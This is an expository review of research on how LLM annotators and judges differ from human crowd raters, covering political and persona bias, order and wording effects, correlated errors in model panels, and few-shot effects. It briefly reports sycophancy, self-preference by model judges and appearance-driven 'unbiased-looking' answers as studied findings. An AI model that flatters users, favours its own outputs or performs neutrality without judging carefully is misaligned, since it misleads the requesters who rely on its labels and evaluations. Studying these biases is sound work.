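Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When the models answered directly, they often called the matter debatable. When they judged two short answers, one for each side, they were much more likely to favour a side, although the prompt allowed a tie. The judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation, so they may have favoured the better-written answer rather than revealed a hidden opinion. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers instead, it became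 extremely neutral. Whatever the cause, a model's stated opinion is a poor guide to which side it will favour as a judge.

Researchers can also train a political leaning into a model and see whether its labels change. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) tested this by further training RoBERTa, an older language model, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and missed more of it from left-leaning outlets. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. This closely resembles opinion bias in a crowd, since the task stayed the same and the labels changed with the rater's politics.

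An easier method is to assign the model a persona in the prompt. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B labelled more content as hate speech with left-wing personas than with right-wing ones, whichever side the content attacked. The left-wing personas could simply have applied a stricter standard. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, became more sensitive to attacks on the persona's own side, which is better evidence of opinion bias. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that assigning a model different personality types changed its hate-speech labels. But *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found no correlation between a persona's score on a political test and its labels for hateful memes.

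A model that adopts a persona is following instructions, so these experiments show that models can imitate biased raters, not that they are biased without a persona. Evidence on ordinary prompts is mixed:

- **News.** *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared model and human ratings of how partisan 250 news segments were. Models from xAI, OpenAI and Google matched people about equally well (R² of 0.82 to 0.84), although earlier work had reported different political leanings for them. If R² comes from a fitted line, as is usual, it would not reveal a model that placed every segment slightly too far left.
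- **A balanced text.** In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three model judges gave a clearly left-leaning response an average score of 50 and a clearly right-leaning one −62. They gave a balanced response 15.5, somewhat left of centre. Without human ratings of the same text, the fault could lie with the judges or with the supposedly balanced response.
- **Tweets about abortion.** In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion according to the human labels. Three open models put the figure at 28% to 44% because they labelled too many tweets as taking no side.

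*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that openly available reward models favoured left-leaning statements, as did reward models trained only on data about what is true.

The abortion result matters for social projection because those three models already erred towards the middle. If they also predicted that most raters would choose the neutral label, asking them for the majority's answer would make that error worse.

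### Reactions to wording and order

The form of a survey question affects people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with whatever statement they are asked about. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for five such effects, using 2,578 pairs of original and altered survey questions. No model followed the human pattern on all five. Every model also changed its answers significantly when questions contained typos or scrambled letters, which people can read despite the errors. Models trained on human feedback reacted less to the changes that sway people but more to the typos.

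Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models a US census survey. The models tended to pick options by position or letter, such as "A". When the researchers randomized the order of the options, the answers moved towards an even split. Much of what looked like an opinion was therefore presentation bias.

These models are now old, but some of the differences persist. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models can lean strongly towards "yes" or "no", depending on the model. It also cites a 2025 study by Braun in which models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency to agree. A warning against saying "yes" too readily could therefore help people but worsen the bias of such a model.

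The closest side-by-side comparison concerns party names. In an earlier experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, ten people labelled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers randomly attached one of four party names, or no name, to each statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models the same statements and instructions. The table shows how much each party name shifted the labels compared with no name, in log-odds. Positive numbers mean more favourable labels.

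| Party name | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +1.18 | +2.37 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | +1.10 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.92 | −2.93 |

The party names pushed people and models in similar directions. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that the effect was larger in models and, unlike in people, extended to the centrist parties. The difference in size is less certain than it appears in the table, because log-odds effects grow when there is less unexplained variation in the labels, and models vary less than people do. The Greens' name made people 22 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive. The effect on models was larger than that (46 points) in a calculation that accounts for differences between statements, but smaller (14 points) in one that does not.

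Newer experiments on order have a similar problem. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models responded to scenarios about a man and a woman in various professions. Whether the man or the woman came first made no significant difference to the answers of about 600 people, but it accounted for 12% of the relevant variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and 27% in GPT-4o's. However, repeated runs of one model usually vary less than answers from hundreds of people, so a shift of the same size would account for a larger share of the variation in the model's answers.

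*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether questions about nearby or distant affordable housing came first. The order shifted one of the main estimates by between 0.10 and 0.37 in four open models and by 0.04 in people. The 95% interval for people, −0.17 to +0.24, includes the shifts in two of the models. The paper notes that it did not test whether models were more sensitive to order than people.

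A model's response biases can also be larger than a crowd's. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while such effects in human surveys are generally modest. Reversing the scale for half of the samples reduced the problem.

People and models are more alike in which texts they find difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared how 13 models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers labelled texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders considerably less often. Texts that divided the coders also divided the models and the crowd. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among the coders and between coders and capable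 models, so this change to the instructions seems to carry over from people to models.

People and models can still disagree when the text gives only weak clues. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) studied whether the tone of political news articles affected how raters judged the articles' ideology. People and models agreed on strongly partisan topics. On election coverage, models without special training linked tone to ideology where people did not, apparently because the models relied on superficial cues. Training on human labels reduced the difference.

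### Errors that do not cancel

A crowd can average out opinion bias if its members disagree. Suppose supporters of a statement score its wording 15 points too neutral and opponents score it 15 points too slanted. The average is correct if the two groups are the same size, but 9 points too neutral if 80% of the crowd are supporters. If a model scores the wording 15 points too neutral on every run, the average of ten runs is still 15 points too neutral.

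Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran each model ten times on the same statements. The Llama models gave almost identical labels every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least consistent, had an agreement score of 0.78 out of 1. Overall, a majority vote over the ten runs did not bring the labels closer to the human ones.

A social-projection instruction can narrow the gap between opposing groups in a crowd. A single model has no such gap, so the instruction can only move its answers towards the majority it predicts. Supporters and opponents in a crowd can overcorrect in opposite directions when given a bias-awareness instruction, and some of their new errors will cancel. A model that overcorrects will tend to do so in the same direction on every similar item.

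Using several different models might restore some of the variety. How much depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes tell us nothing about another's and 1 if they all make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of raters = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. If one rater's score is typically off by 10 points, the average of k raters is typically off by 10 divided by the square root of the effective number:

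| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 10.0 |

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 people. By the formula, the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, going from 9 raters to 100 barely helps.

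On the first dataset, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and an average of 67.5% across members. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a requester needs an answer key to know which judge is best, and on the first dataset the panel did better than a randomly chosen judge would on average.

Changing the prompt or temperature did not make the errors more independent. The effective number was 2.17 with either different wording or a higher temperature, and it fell to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step. Kohli did not test social projection, but it could easily increase the correlation between errors, since it asks every judge to predict the same majority.

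Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the model panel. The same formula gives a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors. The comparison favors people because the answer key was the majority label from the same 100 people. If most of them made the same mistake, it was scored as correct, and any models that avoided it were counted as sharing an error.

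*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using exam questions with known answers. Across 71 models, when two were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so replacing every judge on a panel with a more accurate model may make the panel less diverse.

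Shared mistakes also distort evaluation. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company.

A panel of models can also agree on a pattern that is absent from human labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), four models labelled German TikTok comments as anti-immigrant or not. All four labelled a higher share of comments anti-immigrant under videos from the centre-right CDU/CSU (25% to 38%) than under those from the far-right AfD (22% to 30%). In a crowd's labels for 5,000 comments, the share was roughly the same for every party. A vote among the four models would have made the difference between the parties look well established.

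### Pay, fatigue and memory

Some influences on crowd workers have no clear counterpart in a model. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) studied labels from trained workers who rated search results for Bing. On a scale from 0 to 100, workers gave scores almost 2 points above average at 2 pm and well below average between 2 and 6 am. Scores rose by about 1 point for each hour of continuous work, while workers spent less time on each label as they went on. Thomas and colleagues think tired workers may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check.

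These workers earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush, unlike workers paid per label. A model is not paid and does not tire. Awareness instructions may help people partly by making them slow down and pay attention, and that benefit would not carry over to a model whose mistakes have other causes.

Crowd workers' wish to please the requester has a closer counterpart in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) measures it by having models talk to simulated users with a known opinion and checking whether the models end up agreeing with them. A labelling prompt usually contains no opinion to agree with, but a warning about bias reveals what the requester hopes to see. Both people and models could respond by giving answers that look unbiased instead of judging more carefully.

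Workers also carry impressions from one item to the next. Thomas and colleagues found that when a worker's first label in a session was "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common than usual. A model that receives each item in a fresh prompt cannot do this. It also receives the instruction with every item, while a worker who read a warning at the start may have forgotten it 40 statements later.

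The difference largely disappears when the prompt contains earlier items or worked examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judge received a few graded examples before deciding whether to accept answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, it accepted about 82% of answers, 16 to 27 percentage points more than with balanced examples. An equally large majority of rejections had almost no effect. A requester who adds examples to illustrate a warning could therefore introduce a new bias.

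Egocentric bias also has little counterpart among crowd workers, who seldom rate their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, a comparison that allows for the answer's quality. The preference did not depend on the judge knowing who wrote each answer. Unlike the errors that models share, this bias pulls each judge towards a different answer, so a panel of different models can dilute it, much as a politically mixed crowd dilutes opinion bias.
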